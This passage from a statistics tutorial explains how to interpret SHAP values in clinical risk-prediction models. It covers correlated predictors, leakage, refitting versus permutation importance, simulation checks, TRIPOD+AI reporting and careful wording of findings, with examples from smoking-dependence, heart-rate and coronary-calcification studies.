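| Association: does the predictor go with the outcome? | Correlation coefficient, or outcome rates at each level of the predictor | A single coefficient can miss curves and interactions |
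| Reliance: does the fitted model's output change with it? | Marginal SHAP, or shuffling the predictor in the fitted model | Correlated predictors produce impossible patients |
| Added information: does it improve prediction once the others are known? | Removing it, refitting the model and comparing predictions in new patients | Two overlapping predictors can each look useless |
| Cause: would changing it change what happens to the patient? | Randomised trial, or an observational study designed around that question | Unrecorded differences between patients |

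### A procedure in seven steps

The order matters because an early mistake carries through to later steps. For example, a predictor that leaks the outcome will probably rank near the top in every refit.

1. State the question. The team should write down which row of the table it wants to answer before anyone sees a plot, or it may choose whichever meaning of "risk factor" suits the result. This step has failed if a paper sets out to predict an outcome and ends by recommending treatments.

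2. Inspect the correlation matrix for redundancy and leakage. Korkmaz, Eligüzel and Özdemir (2026), in *Modeling Factors Associated with Smoking Dependence Severity Using Binary Classification-Based Machine Learning*, studied 660 patients at a Turkish stop-smoking clinic. They predicted who would score at least 6 out of 10 on a nicotine-dependence questionnaire. Packs smoked per day had the strongest correlation with the score (0.55), because one of the six questions asks how many cigarettes the patient smokes. The researchers therefore left it out, but kept years of smoking, which the questionnaire does not cover. This step has failed if a remaining predictor helps to define the outcome or was recorded after it.

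3. Validate the model. SHAP will explain a bad model as readily as a good one, so Ponce‐Bobadilla and colleagues advise using it only on a model that performs adequately, and usually reporting the values for test patients. The warning signs are a sharp drop in performance in new patients and predicted risks that do not match the observed ones.

4. Compute SHAP and report the settings. These include the SHAP variant (marginal or conditional), the background patients, the scale, the software version and the patients explained. Changing any of them can change the values even though the model stays the same. If another analyst with the same model and data cannot reproduce the plot, the report is incomplete.

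5. Group correlated predictors, adding up each patient's SHAP values before taking absolute values. A clear sign of trouble is a pair of nearly identical predictors with large SHAP values in opposite directions.

6. Repeat the analysis over refits and seeds, resampling the patients as well. Zhang, Xu and Smith (2026), in *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models*, suggest 1,000 bootstrap samples or several random seeds. In their scheme, a model fails if its leading predictors change rank substantially or have inconsistent directions.

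7. Inspect rare and missing predictors separately. For each rare predictor, the team should report how many patients have it and how many of those had the outcome. If the model accepts missing values, a SHAP beeswarm plot shows them as grey dots. A cluster of grey dots away from zero means that the model is using the fact that a result is missing.

A high correlation in step 2 does not always mean leakage. In *Machine learning-based early detection of abnormal heart rate in critically ill patients*, Ferreira and Elvas (2026) predicted abnormal heart rates 75 minutes ahead in a Lisbon hospital. One predictor, pulse rate, had a correlation of 0.94 with heart rate. Using it is legitimate because staff would have the reading at the time of the prediction. But a high SHAP value for pulse rate would show little more than that a fast heart rate now predicts a fast heart rate later.

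The same study shows why step 3 needs care when patients have many records. The researchers first allowed records from one patient to appear in both the training and test data. When they kept all of a patient's records in one set or the other, the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.82 to 0.78. The paper labels another of its results, the number of false alerts, as a placeholder, so the paper's results deserve some caution.

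The effect of poor calibration on SHAP values depends on the type of miscalibration and the scale of the values. In the smoking study's test patients, the logistic regression predicted an average probability of high dependence of 53%, but 64% had it. Korkmaz and colleagues could correct this by adding a constant to every patient's log-odds. This would change the base value and any SHAP values in percentage points, but not the log-odds SHAP values. In cross-validation, the model also had a calibration slope of 0.72, so its log-odds were too spread out. Correcting the slope would shrink every log-odds SHAP value by 28% without changing the ranking.

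The smoking model also shows what steps 5 and 6 can reveal. Its top predictor by SHAP was the product of age and white-cell count, with a mean absolute value of 0.742. The product of age and neutrophil count, which had a correlation of 0.95 with it, scored 0.584. Their SHAP values mostly cancelled out, leaving a combined value of only 0.243, less than that of the fifth-ranked predictor. The top predictor is also missing from the paper's list of ten variables that the selection procedure kept in at least six of ten cross-validation folds. The procedure kept a blood index called SII in all ten folds, but the final model did not include it.

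Step 7 should also cover any patients the team excluded because of missing values. In *Development and validation of a LASSO-selected machine learning prediction pipeline*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked for calcium deposits in the coronary arteries of people aged 35 to 45 who had attended a health check-up. They excluded 683 people with missing predictors. Of these, 7.0% had calcification, compared with 4.6% of the 4,465 people in the study. They reported this comparison, so readers can see that the excluded group was different.

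Zhang and colleagues would also reject a model whose explanation depends mainly on predictors without a plausible biological mechanism. That rule is too strict for prediction. In Leiden, the decision to order a blood test was a strong predictor with no such mechanism. An implausible predictor is a good reason to check how staff recorded it and whether the model would still work in another hospital.

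### Removing a predictor and refitting the model

Removing a predictor and refitting the model measures the information that the other predictors do not supply. Researchers fit the model with and without the predictor, then compare the two sets of predictions in the same held-out patients. Permutation importance shuffles the predictor's values in the fitted model without refitting the model to adjust for the lost information.

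Shuffling a predictor in a linear regression raises the mean squared error by 2b², where b is the predictor's coefficient per standard deviation. With plenty of data, removing the predictor and refitting raises the error by only b² divided by the predictor's variance inflation factor. In the examples below, every predictor has a standard deviation of 1 and a coefficient of 1 or −1.

| Predictor tested | Rise in error after shuffling | Rise in error after refitting |
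|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated with the others | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Blood pressure in the left arm, with the right arm also in the model (correlation 0.95) | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Both arms together | 7.8 | 3.9 |
| The suppressor x2 in the model x1 − x2 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

Shuffling a predictor's values reduces performance twice as much as refitting the model without it, even when the predictor is uncorrelated with the others, because wrong values harm predictions more than leaving the predictor out. The gap is much larger for the left-arm reading. The fitted model relies on both arms, so shuffling one reading damages its predictions, but a refitted model can get nearly all the same information from the right arm. Shuffling therefore suits an engineer who wants to know how a faulty blood pressure monitor would affect the current model. Refitting suits a hospital deciding whether it needs to measure both arms.

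A team that removed only one arm at a time would find that neither mattered much and might drop both, which would raise the error by 3.9. The team should therefore also test the effect of removing correlated predictors as a group.

The refitted model must exclude every variable that contains the predictor. In the smoking study, the 49 candidate predictors included the product of age with each of 17 blood measurements, so removing age alone would have left 17 variables that contain it. The team should also repeat variable selection and any tuning without the predictor, because the original choices depended on it, and should use only the training patients to do so.

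Korkmaz and colleagues removed whole families of predictors and repeated the selection and fitting in ten-fold cross-validation:

| Predictors available to the model | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|
| All 49 | 0.652 |
| All except the 20 interaction terms | 0.640 |
| All except years of smoking | 0.601 |
| Years of smoking only | 0.678 |
| The 17 blood measurements only | 0.594 |

SHAP ranked an interaction term first, but removing all 20 interaction terms had little effect on performance, because the model still had age, body mass index and the blood measurements. Removing years of smoking reduced performance more, although age could partly replace it (correlation 0.83). A model with only years of smoking did at least as well as the full one. The refits support the paper's conclusion that most of the model's ability to separate patients came from years of smoking. The paper says SHAP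 shows this too, but SHAP ranked years of smoking second and spread importance over several predictors.

Small differences between refits can be due to chance. In a direct comparison, the full model differed from a model using only years of smoking by −0.021 (95% confidence interval −0.052 to +0.012), so the full model could be slightly better or clearly worse.

The test can also be done by adding a predictor. When Li, Guo and colleagues added an estimate of the kidneys' filtration rate to their model, the area under the curve rose by only 0.002. The model already included age, sex and creatinine, which determine this estimate, so the small rise doesn't mean that kidney function is unimportant for calcification.

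The area under the curve is a poor measure for rare predictors. By itself, the strong, rare predictor in the earlier example has an area under the curve of only 0.54, because 99% of patients do not have it. Researchers should also compare predicted and observed risks among the patients who have the predictor. A model without it, and with nothing else to identify these patients, would predict a risk of about 5.5% for them, although half of them die.

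### Simulating outcomes from a known equation

Nobody knows the true equation behind real patients' outcomes, so a plausible SHAP ranking could still be wrong. A team can get round this by keeping the real predictors and inventing the outcomes:

1. Keep the predictor table exactly as it is, including its correlations, rare conditions and missing values.
2. Write an equation for the log-odds of the outcome. Give some predictors a known coefficient and the rest zero, and set the intercept so that the outcome is as common as in the real data.
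3. Calculate each patient's probability and draw a yes-or-no outcome at random from it.
4. Run the whole analysis on the invented outcomes, from imputation to the SHAP plot.
5. Repeat with several hundred new sets of outcomes, and count how often the method ranks the predictors in the equation above the others.

The equation cannot use missing values, so the team must fill them in to create the outcomes, then make them blank again before the analysis starts.

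Chen and colleagues likewise simulated a drug response from real gene measurements. This is more realistic than simulating the predictors too, because correlations between real predictors often cause the method's errors.

Suppose a team simulates deaths from an equation that gives blood pressure in the left arm a coefficient of 0.5 per standard deviation and blood pressure in the right arm a coefficient of zero. The two measurements have a correlation of 0.95, and 10% of patients die. With 3,000 patients, a logistic regression that includes both arms would give the right arm the larger marginal SHAP values in about 10% of the simulated datasets. With 300 patients, it would do so in about a third. A team with 300 patients would learn that it should report the two arms as a group.

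If the method fails, the team can apply SHAP to the known equation instead of a fitted model. Marginal SHAP would then give the right arm zero importance, so the mistakes above must come from fitting the model to too few patients. Conditional SHAP would give the right arm 84% as much importance as the left even with the correct equation, so adding patients would not change that result.

A useful variation is to set every coefficient to zero, which shows how long the longest SHAP bar can be by chance. With 3,000 patients, a 10% death rate and 20 uncorrelated predictors, the longest bar from a logistic regression would typically be about 0.10 in log-odds. A bar of that length in the real analysis would therefore be weak evidence that the predictor is associated with death.

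Passing the test shows only that the method can recover equations like the ones the team tried. A logistic regression will do well if the equation has no curves or interactions, so the team should also try equations that have them. The test also cannot rule out confounding by something the hospital never recorded. To see how much this could distort the explanation, the team can put severity of illness in the equation and then delete the severity column before fitting the model. If the explanation then gives more importance to treatments or blood tests, it could also overstate their importance in the real data.

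### What TRIPOD+AI asks for

Many medical researchers use TRIPOD+AI, a guideline on what to report about a prediction model. Its main checklist has 27 items, divided into 52 subitems (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024, *TRIPOD+AI statement*). It does not include SHAP values, a ranking of predictors or any other explanation of the model's output.

In a secondary account, Zhang and colleagues write that items 12e and 14 "require transparent explanation and fairness evaluation", but item 12e does not mention explanations. It covers how researchers measured the model's performance, such as its discrimination and calibration. Under item 14, researchers should describe any methods they used to address fairness. Item 25 covers the overall interpretation of the main results, which means the study's findings and not how the model uses its predictors.

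A paper can follow the TRIPOD+AI checklist without explaining its model, and a statement that it followed the checklist is not evidence that its SHAP analysis is sound. Collins and colleagues also point out that the checklist is not a tool for judging quality.

Several items still help readers check an explanation. Researchers should report how and when they measured each predictor (9b), how they handled missing data (11) and how they built the model (12c). They should also provide the full model (22) and say whether their code is available (18f). A reader who has a logistic regression's formula and the background means can recalculate its marginal SHAP values by hand. The guideline sets a minimum, so researchers can add the SHAP settings from step 4.

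### Wording a SHAP finding

In the calcification study, pulse ranked fourth of 13 predictors by mean absolute SHAP value. Yet the median pulse in the training data was 79 beats a minute in people with calcification and 80 in people without it, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.39). The sentences below are invented ways to report this finding.

| Wording | Assessment |
|---|---|
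| "Pulse is an important risk factor for coronary calcification." | Bad: it could mean association, reliance or cause, and the two groups had similar pulses. |
| "SHAP showed that pulse is independently associated with calcification." | Bad: SHAP does not test an association. The regression coefficient and its confidence interval would. |
| "Controlling pulse could help to prevent calcification." | Bad: the study did not change anyone's pulse. |
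| "Pulse had the fourth-largest mean absolute SHAP value of the 13 predictors in our logistic regression." | Good: it names the measure and the model, and claims only reliance. |

The good version should include the two medians so that readers do not assume the groups differ. Adding an interval for the rank would make it better still.

In the body of their paper, Li, Guo and colleagues call the rankings "model-attribution results rather than causal effects" and warn that correlated predictors may share credit. They repeat the caveat about causes in the caption of the SHAP plot. Their discussion then offers a biological explanation for most of the leading predictors, suggesting, for example, that pulse may reflect the stiffness of blood vessels. They label these explanations as hypotheses, but a reader could easily take the SHAP ranking as support for them.

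The other two recent studies also state the limits of SHAP. Korkmaz and colleagues write that their values are not evidence of "biological interaction or of independent effects", and cite the combined figure for the two overlapping blood-count terms as the reason for caution. Ferreira and Elvas say that SHAP values "describe association within the fitted model". They are right to rule out a causal reading, but "reliance" would be clearer than "association", which normally means a relationship among patients.

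Caveats are also easy to leave out of an abstract. The calcification abstract says that SHAP identified "the most influential predictors", without warning that these may not be causes, and a reader could think the predictors influence the arteries. "The predictors that the model relied on most" would avoid this misreading.
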